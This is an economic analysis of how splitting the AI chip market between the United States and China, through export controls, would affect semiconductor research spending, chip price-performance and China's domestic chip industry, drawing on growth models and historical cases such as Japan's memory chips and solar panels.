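In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, and that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country. He also argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The reward route would then apply to Huawei, which would have more reason to invest if it could count on Chinese buyers. This argument could hold even if Nvidia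 can easily pay for its own research.

Amodei thinks the United States should not sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them. He has argued since early 2025 that export controls help democratic countries stay ahead in AI. Someone who holds this view can accept that Nvidia would do a little more research if it had Chinese customers and still think the controls are worthwhile.

Both men have a commercial interest. Nvidia would gain the sales, while Anthropic uses Nvidia chips and would rather its Chinese competitors not get them.

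The two halves of Amodei's proposal would affect research differently, because toolmakers depend on sales to China far more than Nvidia does. If the elasticity of research spending with respect to sales is 0.7, a toolmaker that lost a third of its sales would cut its research by about a quarter. Toolmakers also have smaller profits than Nvidia to absorb the loss.

In *Back & Forth 5*, Marco Macchiavelli, who worked on the study with Crosignani, stressed the revenue and profit that American firms lose because of controls. Two CSIS experts, Navin Girishankar and Matt Borman, agreed that controls reduce sales but replied that the relevant measure is a firm's position relative to its competitors. That is a reasonable test of a security policy, but a forecast of AI progress has to use the absolute amount of research, because a lead over a slower rival does not make chips improve faster.

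### Choosing a low, middle and high response

The estimate needs the share of sales lost, s, and a response, ε:

research with the split ÷ research without it = (1 − s)^ε

A response of 1 reproduces Long's assumption that research falls in proportion to sales. The table gives the cut in research for three values.

| Scenario | Sales lost | Low (ε = 0.2) | Middle (ε = 0.7) | High (ε = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
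| Present split | 10% | 2% | 7% | 10% |
| Wider split | 24% | 5% | 17% | 24% |
| Two blocs | 40% | 10% | 30% | 40% |

The low value fits a seller that returns more cash to shareholders than it spends on research and can sell its chips elsewhere during a shortage. It is close to the weaker drug estimate and is the right starting point for Nvidia while demand exceeds supply. The middle value suits a split that companies expect to outlast the shortage. It is based on Nvidia's record and on job cuts at suppliers hit by controls, neither of which directly measures how lost sales change research spending. The high value suits a firm with little spare cash, such as Intel in 2025, or a forecast over a decade, because the industry has spent a roughly constant share of its revenue on research over long periods.

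BCG's worst case, a 60% cut in research spending after a 37% fall in revenue, implies an elasticity of about 2. This estimate is worth using only for a company that would cut research to avoid disappointing its shareholders. A forecaster who applied it to the whole industry would need to explain why American firms would behave that way now when they did not after 2019.

The share of sales lost should be measured for the same firms whose research is being estimated. In the Wider split at the high value, the right figure for a claim about American innovation is Long's full loss of $14 billion. For a claim about the pace of AI, it is the $5 billion to $9 billion that remains after counting research by other firms outside China.

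Nvidia's current research spending of roughly $31 billion a year already reflects the Present split. Without the split, Nvidia would be spending about $0.7 billion more a year at the low value, $2.4 billion more at the middle value and $3.4 billion more at the high value. Its research spending grew 64% in the year to July 2026. At that rate, the split has set its research budget back by between two weeks and two and a half months.

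## Estimating how research spending changes chip performance

A 24% cut in research spending, the high estimate for the Wider split, would slow chip progress by 24% if progress were proportional to spending. The slowdown would be much smaller if companies dropped their least promising projects, or work that duplicated a rival's. Published models imply a slowdown of about 2% to 24%, and the choice within that range affects the result more than almost any other number in the calculation.

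### The research equation

Economists usually relate research to progress like this:

growth in hardware efficiency = θ × R^λ × H^(−φ)

R is yearly research spending. H is the efficiency chips have already reached, such as operations per dollar. The constant θ makes the formula match observed growth.

The exponent λ measures the returns to research. If λ is 1, doubling the budget doubles the rate of progress. If λ is lower, progress less than doubles because some of the extra money pays for duplicated work or higher salaries. The exponent φ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as chips improve. If φ is zero, a constant budget produces a constant rate of progress. If it is positive, the same budget buys less progress each year.

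For a one-time cut c in research, θ cancels out, and at first

growth with the cut ÷ growth without it = (1 − c)^λ

Over a longer period φ matters too. For progress to stay steady, research must grow just fast enough to offset the increasing difficulty, which gives

growth of H = (λ ÷ φ) × growth of R

The ratio λ ÷ φ is therefore the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research. These formulas use continuous growth rates, so chips that improve 1.35-fold a year have a growth rate of ln(1.35), or 0.30.

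### Eighteen times as many researchers

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) measured how much research it took to keep this going. They added up the research spending of chip makers and equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of a diversified firm's research spending went to semiconductors. They then divided the total by the pay of a highly skilled worker to get an "effective" number of researchers, which can be compared across decades with very different wages.

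By this count, doubling transistor density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research therefore doubled a little over four times while density doubled roughly 21 times, or about five times for each doubling of research.

This is strong evidence that φ is positive. It is much weaker evidence about λ, because research rose smoothly for decades, with no sudden cut to learn from.

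### Where the published values come from

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023), a study of how fast AI could go from automating a fifth of cognitive work to automating all of it, fits a version of the equation to price-performance. Davidson adjusted Bloom and colleagues' spending data for inflation, extended them beyond 2015 and compared cumulative spending with operations per dollar. The growth rates are continuously compounded.

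| Period | Doublings of efficiency per doubling of research | Growth in operations per dollar | Growth in cumulative research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 2008–2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 2006–2022, graphics chips only | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |

Davidson uses 5.2. If we ignore duplicated work, that corresponds to λ = 1 and φ = 1 ÷ 5.2, or 0.19. Davidson calls the report's investment estimates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

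*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy, has a much lower central value for λ, 0.14. This is the product of two numbers, neither of which comes from chips. The first, 0.4, is an estimate of the returns to human labour on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually good records. The second, 0.35, is based on the reasoning that a 1% rise in research spending adds only about 0.35% more research labour. The lowest value for λ, 0.0625, comes from setting both numbers to 0.25, and the highest, 1, from setting both to 1.

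For φ, GATE divides 0.4 by Davidson's 5.2 and gets 0.0769. The last parameter, θ = 0.192, makes the equation reproduce 27.5% yearly growth at a research budget of $100 billion. Epoch AI made a rough estimate of that budget. It took Intel's $17.5 billion in 2022, assumed that the second-largest spender spent half as much, the third a third as much, and so on through 100 firms, and rounded the resulting $90 billion up to $100 billion.

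These values do not fit together well. GATE derives φ from a λ of 0.4 but then uses a λ of 0.14, so its ratio λ ÷ φ is 1.8 instead of 5.2. With GATE's values, research would have to grow about 18% a year to sustain 35% yearly progress. With Davidson's ratio of 5.2, 6% would be enough, which is close to the historical record. Keeping that ratio with a λ of 0.14 would require a φ of about 0.027. The mismatch makes little difference over ten years but a large one over several decades.

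### How fast AI chips are improving

In the latest measurement, Epoch AI found that computation per dollar rose 49% a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025. That short period includes one large jump, to Blackwell, but the rate is the same over a longer period. Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300, first sold in 2025, does about 37 times as much computation per dollar as the P100 of 2016.

Other measurements are lower. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that the speed of Nvidia's data centre chips on 16-bit numbers grew 62% a year, doubling every 1.43 years. Their release prices rose 15% a year, doubling about every five years, which implies that performance per dollar grew about 41% a year. Davidson's 28% for graphics chips is a continuous rate, equivalent to 32% a year.

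Some popular figures are much higher because they include gains from switching to shorter number formats. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, compares chips working with 16-bit numbers to later ones working with as few as 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that this nearly doubles the apparent rate of progress. Memory has also improved more slowly than processors. Its size and speed doubled every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so tasks that have to wait for data speed up less than the headline figure suggests.

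Forecasters often divide the gain in computing per unit of chip area into about 25% a year from denser transistors and 10% from better design (more operations per transistor). Together these multiply computing per unit of area by about 1.38 each year (1.25 × 1.1), with density contributing roughly 70% of the growth. The split is less certain than the total, and neither includes changes in the price per unit of area.

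Prices also depend on margins. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e does about 2.5 times as much computation per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because Google pays little more than the cost of production while Nvidia's customers also pay Nvidia's margin.

### The worked example

Suppose that chips would improve 35% a year without a split. This is below the recent rate of 49% but close to the longer-term rate, and a moderate figure is safer for a ten-year projection. The table uses the high estimates of the research cut, which assume that research spending falls in proportion to sales.

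| Scenario | Research cut | Yearly gain if λ = 0.14 | Yearly gain if λ = 1 | Shortfall after ten years if λ = 0.14 | Shortfall after ten years if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No split | none | 35% | 35% | none | none |
| Present split | 10% | 34.4% | 31.0% | 4% | 26% |
| Wider split | 24% | 33.5% | 25.6% | 11% | 51% |
| Two blocs | 40% | 32.2% | 19.7% | 19% | 70% |

Without a split, a dollar buys 20 times as much computing after ten years. In the Wider split, it buys 18 times as much if λ is 0.14, which puts chips four and a half months behind. If λ is 1, it buys less than 10 times as much, which puts them 2.4 years behind.

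For the middle estimates of the research cut (7%, 17% and 30%), the shortfalls at λ = 0.14 are 3%, 7% and 14%. A λ of 0.4, which is worth considering for a long split, gives a shortfall of 27% for the full 24% cut. GATE's 0.14 assumes that changes in budget mainly affect pay and other costs, so engineers mostly stay in the industry when budgets fall. That is plausible for a year or two, but over a decade engineers can move to other industries and students can choose other subjects.

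The table leaves out φ after the cut, which makes the shortfalls slightly too large. An industry that has made less progress has used up fewer of the easy ideas, so its next improvements take less research. With Davidson's values, the Wider split leaves chips 44% worse after ten years instead of 51%, and by then the yearly gain has recovered from 25.6% to about 29%. It eventually returns to 35% if the smaller budget grows as fast as the larger one would have.

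A cut in research causes a lasting slowdown only if research also grows more slowly afterward. At Davidson's ratio, each percentage point off the growth of research eventually lowers the growth of price-performance by about five points. Losing a market that would have grown faster than the rest of the world therefore matters more than its current size suggests.

Physical limits may matter as much as a split. GATE assumes that progress slows as chips approach an efficiency ceiling 100,000 times that of an H100. This slowdown alone would cut the improvement over ten years from 20-fold to about 14-fold and reduce the yearly gain to 26%. The ceiling may be too high, because Epoch AI calculated it from the energy needed for 4-bit arithmetic, while the H100 figure is for 16-bit arithmetic. Using 16 bits for both would lower the ceiling more than tenfold.

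### Whose research the cut affects

R covers all the research that improves chips, so the cut has to be measured as a share of the total. In the Wider split, American firms would spend $14 billion less, which is 24% of their own research but 14% of GATE's $100 billion total. After counting research by the foreign firms that win their customers, the net loss is $5 billion to $9 billion, or 5% to 9%. Even at λ = 1, the yearly gain would then be between 31% and 33%, rather than the 25.6% in the table.

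The right total for research spending is debatable. Davidson used roughly $80 billion for semiconductor research in 2022. He also considered a wider total of about $400 billion that included computing and electronics, and a narrower one for AI chip design, which was probably only a few billion dollars in 2021. He argues that the narrow total is more relevant in the short run, when designers adapt existing processes to AI, and the wide one in the long run, when progress needs new kinds of computing. A cut in Nvidia's research spending could be a large share of the narrow total but would be a tiny share of the wide one.

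The effect of a research cut depends on which companies make it. Nvidia and AMD pay for chip design, while foundries and toolmakers pay for most of the increase in density. If the Present split reduced research by 10% at chip designers only, it would affect just the design part, about 30% of the gain. At λ = 1, yearly progress would fall from 35% to about 34%, compared with 31% if the whole industry made the same cut. A ban on selling chipmaking tools to China would affect the larger part, which comes from density.

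Memory is another exception. South Korean memory makers would gain sales in the Wider split, so they might do more research on memory, the part of the chip that has improved most slowly.

### Does progress follow time or money?

Some forecasters doubt that moderate changes in investment affect chip progress at all. In rough fits to data up to about 2010, time predicts Moore's law slightly better than cumulative investment does. Shifting the investment figures by three years to allow for a lag makes little difference.

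If chip progress depends on time rather than research spending, λ is close to zero and the research cut barely slows it. This could be because chip making advances in sequence. Engineers need the tools and lessons of one process before they can develop the next, and they use today's chips to design tomorrow's. Neither extra money nor a modest cut would then change the pace much.

The main problem with this view is that nobody expects progress to continue if investment stops. If a very large cut would end the trend, a moderate one should at least slow it. Companies would also have had little reason to pay for an 18-fold rise in research if progress came with time anyway. Competition is a reasonable explanation for the rise, since each company has to keep up with its rivals, which can push up total research even when much of it is duplicated. But this is a reason to think λ is low, not that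 it is zero.

Davidson's figures allow a crude test of whether research predicts chip performance better than a time trend does. Up to 2008, operations per dollar grew 61% a year while cumulative research grew 8.5%, a ratio of 7.1. After 2008, growth in cumulative research slowed to 5.4%. Extending the time trend would have predicted 61% growth in operations per dollar again, and applying the earlier ratio would have predicted 38%. Actual growth was 23%, so the research-based forecast was closer, but both were far too high. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress* compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production across many technologies and found the same pattern. When one method was badly wrong, the other usually missed in the same direction.

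The test is inconclusive because companies may have slowed their investment after 2008 when they saw that progress was getting harder. In that case, slower research was partly a result of slower progress.

The AI boom should provide better evidence, because it has pushed research spending far above its earlier trend. Nvidia spent about $5.3 billion on research in 2022 and now spends at a rate of about $31 billion a year. That increase is about a quarter of GATE's world total. A quarter more research would raise a yearly gain of 35% to about 46% if λ is 1, but only to about 36% if λ is 0.14. If chips improve no faster in the early 2030s than they did before the boom, low values of λ will look much more likely, and the case that a split slows chip progress through research will be weak.

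### Research takes years to reach the market

Chips on sale in 2026 do not show the full effect of the AI boom's research spending on performance, because much of that research has not yet produced anything to sell. Manufacturing processes take longer to develop than chip designs, and some ideas take decades to reach production. Researchers demonstrated the principle behind EUV lithography in 1986, more than 30 years before chip makers used it in mass production.

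Much of Blackwell's jump in price-performance therefore came from work that companies began before the boom. The jump is poor evidence that higher spending has sped up progress or that losing Chinese customers has done no harm.

Davidson's model has a second source of delay. In his example, yearly research spending had been growing about 5% a year and begins to grow 17% a year. Efficiency would eventually grow at 5.2 × 17%, or 88%, a continuous rate that doubles it about every nine months. But reaching that rate would take more than ten years, because cumulative spending would still consist mostly of older research.

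The delay before research affects chips reduces a split's effect on near-term forecasts. Suppose chips reflect research done four years earlier. Ten years after the Wider split begins, chips reflect only six years of reduced research, so the shortfall is 35% instead of 51% at λ = 1, and 7% instead of 11% at λ = 0.14. After five years, they reflect only one year of reduced research, and the shortfall is 7% even at λ = 1. The research effect of a split that begins now is therefore nearly negligible for someone who expects transformative AI around 2031, but not for someone who expects it in the 2040s.

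### When AI does some of the research

The calculation so far assumes that human engineers do the research, but AI already does a little of it. Google has used machine learning to arrange the blocks of circuitry on several generations of its TPU chips, although outside researchers have disputed whether this method works better than standard design software. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, an AI system that writes and tests programs, had simplified an arithmetic circuit planned for a later TPU. Each example covers only one step in a long process, and neither shows how much sooner a whole chip generation could arrive.

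Estimates of the larger effect come from theory. Davidson treats AI as extra research labour and calculates that once AI could do roughly 25% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, it would contribute about as much to price-performance as rising human investment. The true threshold is probably higher, because the simple version of his model leaves out bottlenecks such as running test wafers through hundreds of steps at a foundry, which faster thinking does not shorten much.

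AI could make chip progress more sensitive to research spending. GATE's λ is low partly because skilled engineers are scarce, so a bigger budget mostly raises their pay. A company that can add AI labour by renting more computers does not face the same shortage, so λ would rise from 0.14 towards 0.4. A given percentage cut in research spending would then slow progress more than it does today.

More productive research would also make up for a smaller budget. If the remaining engineers became 32% more productive, that would offset a 24% cut in their number. But AI tools would also have made engineers more productive without the split, so the gap between the two cases would remain.

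That gap closes only if funding for chip research stops depending on chip sales. This is already partly true for Google and Amazon, which design chips mainly for their own use. They can fund the research from other income, so a closed Chinese market gives them little reason to cut it.

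## Counting the second chip industry that a split creates

The calculation so far counts lost sales as money that leaves chip making. But Chinese buyers who lose access to Nvidia can spend that money on Chinese chips, so a lasting split gives the world two chip industries, each with its own learning curve and research programme.

### What a second industry adds and what it wastes

The most certain loss from a split is that both sides pay the same fixed costs. Suppose that a new manufacturing process takes $16 billion of research, roughly what TSMC spends per generation, and that the world buys 5 million wafers made with it. Research then adds $3,200 to the cost of each wafer. If the market splits 60:40 and each side spends $16 billion on its own process, research adds about $5,300 per wafer on the larger side and $8,000 on the smaller one.

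The two sides also stop learning from each other's production, though producers learned only 14% to 30% as much from a rival's chip as from one of their own.

A second industry can also speed up progress in other ways. If research spending falls by a smaller percentage than sales when a market shrinks, two smaller markets will together fund more research than one large market did. A protected newcomer may later compete in other countries and force the leader to improve. It may also try designs that the leader had no reason to try. For example, Huawei cannot use the best factories, so it is putting much of its effort into building clusters of as many as 100,000 weaker chips. The leading side benefits from these gains only if products or ideas still move between the two markets.

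### Japan's closed market for memory chips

Around 1980, Japanese firms became large exporters of the 16K memory chip, which stores about 16,000 bits. American firms complained that Japan's market was closed to them. They had 88% of sales in the US and 72% in other countries, but only 13% in Japan, even though memory chips are cheap to ship and different makers' chips work equally well. In *Market Access and International Competition*, Baldwin and Krugman (1986) asked whether the closed market had given Japanese firms the volume they needed to compete abroad.

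Baldwin and Krugman's model has six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. Each firm chooses its capacity when the chip generation begins and keeps it until the end. The share of chips that work rises with the number of batches a firm has made, so a firm with more capacity ends up with a lower cost per chip. Baldwin and Krugman took the learning exponent, 0.28, from an American government study. That exponent corresponds to a learning rate of about 18%, close to what later research found for memory chips.

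Baldwin and Krugman had no data on costs, so they inferred them by assuming that every firm just broke even at the average price of $1.47. By this estimate, American firms' costs were about 6% lower than Japanese firms' at equal output. The model reproduced the small American share in Japan only with a hidden barrier equal to a 26% tariff. Baldwin and Krugman then changed the barriers and let firms enter or leave until no additional firm could enter at a profit.

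| | Japan closed (what happened) | Both markets open | Both markets closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price in the United States | $1.47 | about $1.30 | $1.49 |
| Average price in Japan | $1.47 | $1.37 | $2.19 |
| American firms | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Japanese firms | 3 | 0 | 5 |

In this model, no Japanese firm enters if markets are open. Without protected home sales, a Japanese firm makes fewer chips, which raises its costs and reduces its sales further. Closing the Japanese market created the second industry, but it also raised prices by 13% in the United States and 7% in Japan. Baldwin and Krugman concluded that the policy cost Japan more than it gained.

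The last column, in which each country puts a 100% tariff on the other's chips, is the closest to Two blocs. Compared with open markets, the price rises 15% in the United States and 60% in Japan. The increase is larger in Japan because its market is smaller, so its firms have fewer buyers and learn less.

The model leaves out research, so new chip generations arrive on schedule whoever sells the current one, and a second industry can neither speed up nor delay the next. Baldwin and Krugman point out that experience with one memory chip may also help a firm make the next. If so, the closed market helped Japan more than the table shows, and Japanese firms did go on to dominate the 64K generation. The model also has to assume that firms competed surprisingly gently, because otherwise only a couple of them could have survived with such strong learning. Weaker learning would explain the number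 of firms equally well and would make the price differences smaller.

China's AI chip makers are also in a much worse position than the Japanese firms were. The Japanese firms' costs were within about 6% of American costs, and they were not cut off from the best chipmaking tools. They also sold memory chips, which are interchangeable, whereas a customer who leaves Nvidia usually has to adapt its software.

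### Solar panels without a world market

Solar power gives a more recent estimate. *Quantifying the cost savings of global solar photovoltaic supply chains* (Helveston, He and Davidson, 2022) relates panel prices in each of the United States, Germany and China, from 2006 or 2007 to 2020, to the total capacity installed worldwide and the price of polysilicon, the main raw material. Each doubling of world capacity cut prices by 20% in Germany, 26% in the United States and 33% in China.

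They then imagined that each country had gradually closed itself off over ten years. Every year a smaller share of the panels installed abroad counted towards a country's experience, until only those installed at home did. The amount each country installed stayed the same.

| Country | Actual price per kilowatt, 2020 | Price with national supply chains | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | $250 | $387 | 54% |
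| Germany | $357 | $652 | 83% |
| United States | $424 | $877 | 107% |

By 2030, a split that begins in 2020 raises prices much less, by only 19% to 30% depending on the country and on how fast installation grows. The increase is smaller because every country starts with a large stock of shared experience, and world capacity grows by only 11% to 16% a year after that. A split raises prices more when it comes early in a technology's growth, and AI chips are closer to solar panels in 2006 than in 2020 because their sales have been doubling yearly.

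The solar percentages are still too high to apply to chips. Helveston and colleagues assume that every country learns equally from a panel installed anywhere, so a small country that is cut off loses most of its experience. A chip maker learns mainly from its own production, so it would lose less. Their learning rates also include the effects of research and the savings from larger factories, so adding a separate research effect to the solar result would count the same loss twice. On the other hand, they leave out the cost of building a complete national supply chain from nothing, which would be enormous for advanced chips.

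China was the leader in solar, making 78% of the world's panels in 2021, and the United States had the most to lose by cutting itself off. The positions are reversed in AI chips. The study also mentions an argument for separate markets: cheap Chinese silicon panels may have driven out thin-film panels, a technology in which American firms were strong. Nobody has measured whether thin film would have become cheaper if it had survived, so the benefit of preserving a second technology is only a possibility.

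### China's AI chip industry in late 2026

The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia's share of China's market for data centre AI chips fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's reached 28%, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The next largest were Alibaba's chip unit T-Head with 7%, the specialist AI chip designer Cambricon with 5%, Baidu's Kunlunxin with 4% and Hygon with 3%, according to Zhang's *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026) in China's state-run Global Times.

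Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000, up from just over 300,000. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), a Chinese report on the same data, reports that nine of the eleven Chinese makers IDC follows shipped more than the year before. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it counted. Nvidia had not yet begun shipping H200s to China, so many of the 678,000 chips were probably smuggled or came from resellers.

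Other estimates put Chinese makers further ahead. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reported in July that domestic chips held more than half the market. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said Huawei's Ascend chips alone outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), a Russian report from October. That contradicts IDC's count for the first half, though Xu may have meant later months.

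China supplied about 6% of the world's AI chips by value in the first half of 2026 and the United States about 94%, according to a Chinese think tank's estimate that Zhang cites. China accounted for 20% to 30% of demand. The research firm TrendForce expects shipments of high-end AI chips in China to grow 83% in 2026, to 5 million, a total that probably includes foreign chips. The world market grew by more than 80% in the first half of the year, so Chinese makers have to grow that fast just to keep their share.

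#### Factories

SMIC is the only Chinese foundry that can make 7-nanometre-class chips, according to James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. In the second quarter of 2026, it was using 93.7% of its capacity and raising prices. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter, 90.8% of it from China, according to Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles*. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe SMIC's 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate limit on China's AI chips than the skill of its designers.

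SMIC is improving within that class. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, describes a teardown of a Huawei phone processor made on N+3, SMIC's newest process. N+3 packs transistors more densely than SMIC's earlier processes but is still well behind foreign rivals in energy efficiency.

In early 2025, the Financial Times reported the best-known figure for SMIC's yield: the share of working Ascend chips had risen from 20% to 40% within a year. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, an analysis of American AI policy from that time, explains why such gains are possible without EUV machines. SMIC prints each fine layer in several passes with older machines, as TSMC and Samsung once did at 7 nanometres. The extra steps cause more defects, but the rising yield means SMIC is moving down its own learning curve.

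#### Memory

High-bandwidth memory is the other bottleneck. Since December 2024, American rules have kept SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron from selling it to China as a separate component, though Huawei had stockpiled some before then. SemiAnalysis estimated that in 2025 Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million AI processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon, but finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked memory. Huawei's Ascend 950 chips are its first to use memory of its own design, though the company has published little about how it makes them.

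ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's leading maker of ordinary DRAM, earned 118.7 billion yuan ($17.8 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, about seven times as much as a year earlier. Its chief executive, Cao Kanyu, credited new capacity and high prices during a worldwide shortage. He also said that fuller factories had lowered the fixed cost per chip and that better yields had cut production costs. CXMT began mass-producing its fifth generation of DRAM in September, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026). High-bandwidth memory is harder to make, and Zhang still lists it, along with packaging, among the limits on Chinese output.

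#### Tools and money

China cannot buy EUV machines, so it is trying to build them. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 more likely. ASML's own machines took more than a decade to get from prototypes to mass production.

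The Chinese government pays for much of the effort. In May 2024 it set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Rhodium Group argues that state money lets Chinese chip makers keep operating despite low yields that would bankrupt an ordinary firm. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028.

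#### The gap to Nvidia

*China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 article by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, compared Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans. Nvidia's best chip was then about five times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire expected the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. The first chips Huawei planned for 2026 were slightly weaker on paper than its existing Ascend 910C.

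Huawei has since moved the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, up three quarters to the first quarter of 2027. Huawei says that each generation doubles the computing power of the last, so the 960DT would roughly halve the gap McGuire projected for 2027 if the company can make it in volume. That is doubtful, because Huawei admitted at the event where it announced the new date that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). It had also just raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60%, blaming scarce components (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*).

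### Did the controls speed China up?

Jensen Huang has repeatedly argued that American controls forced Nvidia to hand a $50 billion market to Huawei. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute in China, makes a longer-term argument in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). Nvidia's customers depend on CUDA, its programming platform, but once Chinese developers have adapted their software to other chips, they have less reason to return, even if the controls end.

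Orders support this view. Huawei's shipments nearly doubled while Nvidia's fell by more than 500,000 chips. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in a new data centre. SMIC's profit nearly tripled in the second quarter of 2026, so it has more to invest.

McGuire makes the best case that limits on chipmaking tools hold China back. SMIC cannot get past the 7-nanometre class without better machines, so Huawei can neither match Nvidia's chips nor make enough weaker ones to compensate. In the middle estimate, Huawei produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and about 1% in 2027. Even if Huawei made a hundred times as many chips by 2027, it would produce less than half of Nvidia's total.

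Evidence from the year since then mostly supports McGuire. The middle estimate assumed a million Huawei chips in 2026, and 572,000 in six months points to slightly more. SMIC is still in the 7-nanometre class, and Chinese developers still train their best models largely on Nvidia chips. Chen agrees that training is harder to move, because thousands of chips have to work together for months. McGuire's weakest claim was that Beijing was refusing American chips as a negotiating tactic. China later restricted imports of the much better H200, which looks more like protection of its own industry.

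That last point also weakens Huang's case. If Beijing would have kept Nvidia out anyway, American controls created Huawei's protected market only in part or not at all. Chinese analysts whom Ma quotes on SMIC's results say the move to domestic chips will continue whether Washington tightens or relaxes its rules.

The two arguments are about different controls. Limits on selling chips to China give Chinese makers more orders, while limits on selling chipmaking tools restrict how many chips they can make. When factories are nearly full, extra orders mainly raise prices, as they have at Huawei and SMIC. The higher profits can pay for new factories later, but the tool limits determine how good those factories are. So far, the controls have probably increased China's effort but reduced its output.

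CSIS argues that controls can slow China's progress but not stop it, and blames some of China's success on badly designed rules. After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly modified chips, the A800 and H800, for another year. Rhodium Group found a similar gap in the limits on chipmaking tools, since Japan and the Netherlands still let their companies service machines already in Chinese factories. If governments close such gaps, China won't be able to progress as fast as it has so far, but a working Chinese EUV machine would let it progress faster.

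### Estimating the two sides separately

The estimate needs each side's share of world chip spending, its research and the part of its research that helps the other side. Research on each side, as a share of what the whole world would have spent without the split, is

research = (share of world sales)^ε

where ε is the response of research to sales. Using the formula for a newly protected industry assumes that it spends as an established one would in a market of that size. State funding could push the true figure higher.

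The research that moves the leader's chips forward is then

useful research = leader's research + κ × other side's research

Here κ is the share of the other side's work that is new to the leader and reaches it. A process that SMIC develops today adds almost nothing at TSMC, which developed an equivalent years ago, so κ is small even when engineers and papers move freely between the two sides. A new way of linking chips could add more. The leader's useful research replaces R in the research equation.

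The world total adds up what buyers on both sides get for their money:

world total = sum over both sides of (share of spending × price-performance relative to no split)

A claim that a split slows the best chips should rest on the leader's figure, and a claim about the world's computing power should rest on the total. The two figures can move in opposite directions, so substituting one for the other is a serious error.

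### The two blocs worked through

In Two blocs, the American side keeps 60% of sales and the other side has 40%. In the table, 100 is the level of research without a split.

| Response ε | American side's research | Other side's research | World research | κ at which the leader breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 90 | 83 | about 170 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 53 | about 120 | 57% |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 100 | 100% |

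World research rises in the first two rows, but the leader still slows unless enough of the other side's work reaches it. At the middle response, more than half of that work would have to be new and reach the leader to prevent a slowdown. The "Two blocs" scenario assumes that know-how stops crossing between the two sides, so κ is zero and the leader slows in every row. A split could speed up the best chips only if ideas keep crossing and firms barely cut research when they lose sales.

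If the American side has 70% of the research, its yearly gain in price-performance falls from 35% to 33% when the returns to research, λ, are 0.14, and to 23% when λ is 1. After ten years, a dollar buys 14% less computing than it would have without the split if λ is 0.14, and 59% less if λ is 1. American-side chips are then about six months behind in the first case and three years behind in the second. These figures leave out higher production costs, which add only about 4% to the price of Nvidia's chips.

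The other side's chips start out much worse. In late 2025, Huawei's best chip was about a fifth as powerful as Nvidia's. If it costs somewhat less, it is reasonable to start by assuming a third as much computing per dollar. Even before any slowdown, the world total would be 73% of the unsplit level, with 60% from the American side and 13% from the other.

What happens next depends on whether the other side catches up. It has less money but easier problems, since others have already solved them. Putting 53 against 70 into the research equation, with either GATE's or Davidson's values, changes a threefold gap to between 2.6-fold and 3.5-fold after ten years. The equation doesn't account for missing EUV machines, so the table also includes a wider gap and complete catch-up.

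| Other side's computing per dollar after ten years, compared with the American side's | World total if λ = 0.14 | World total if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 55% | 26% |
| One third | 63% | 30% |
| Equal | 86% | 41% |

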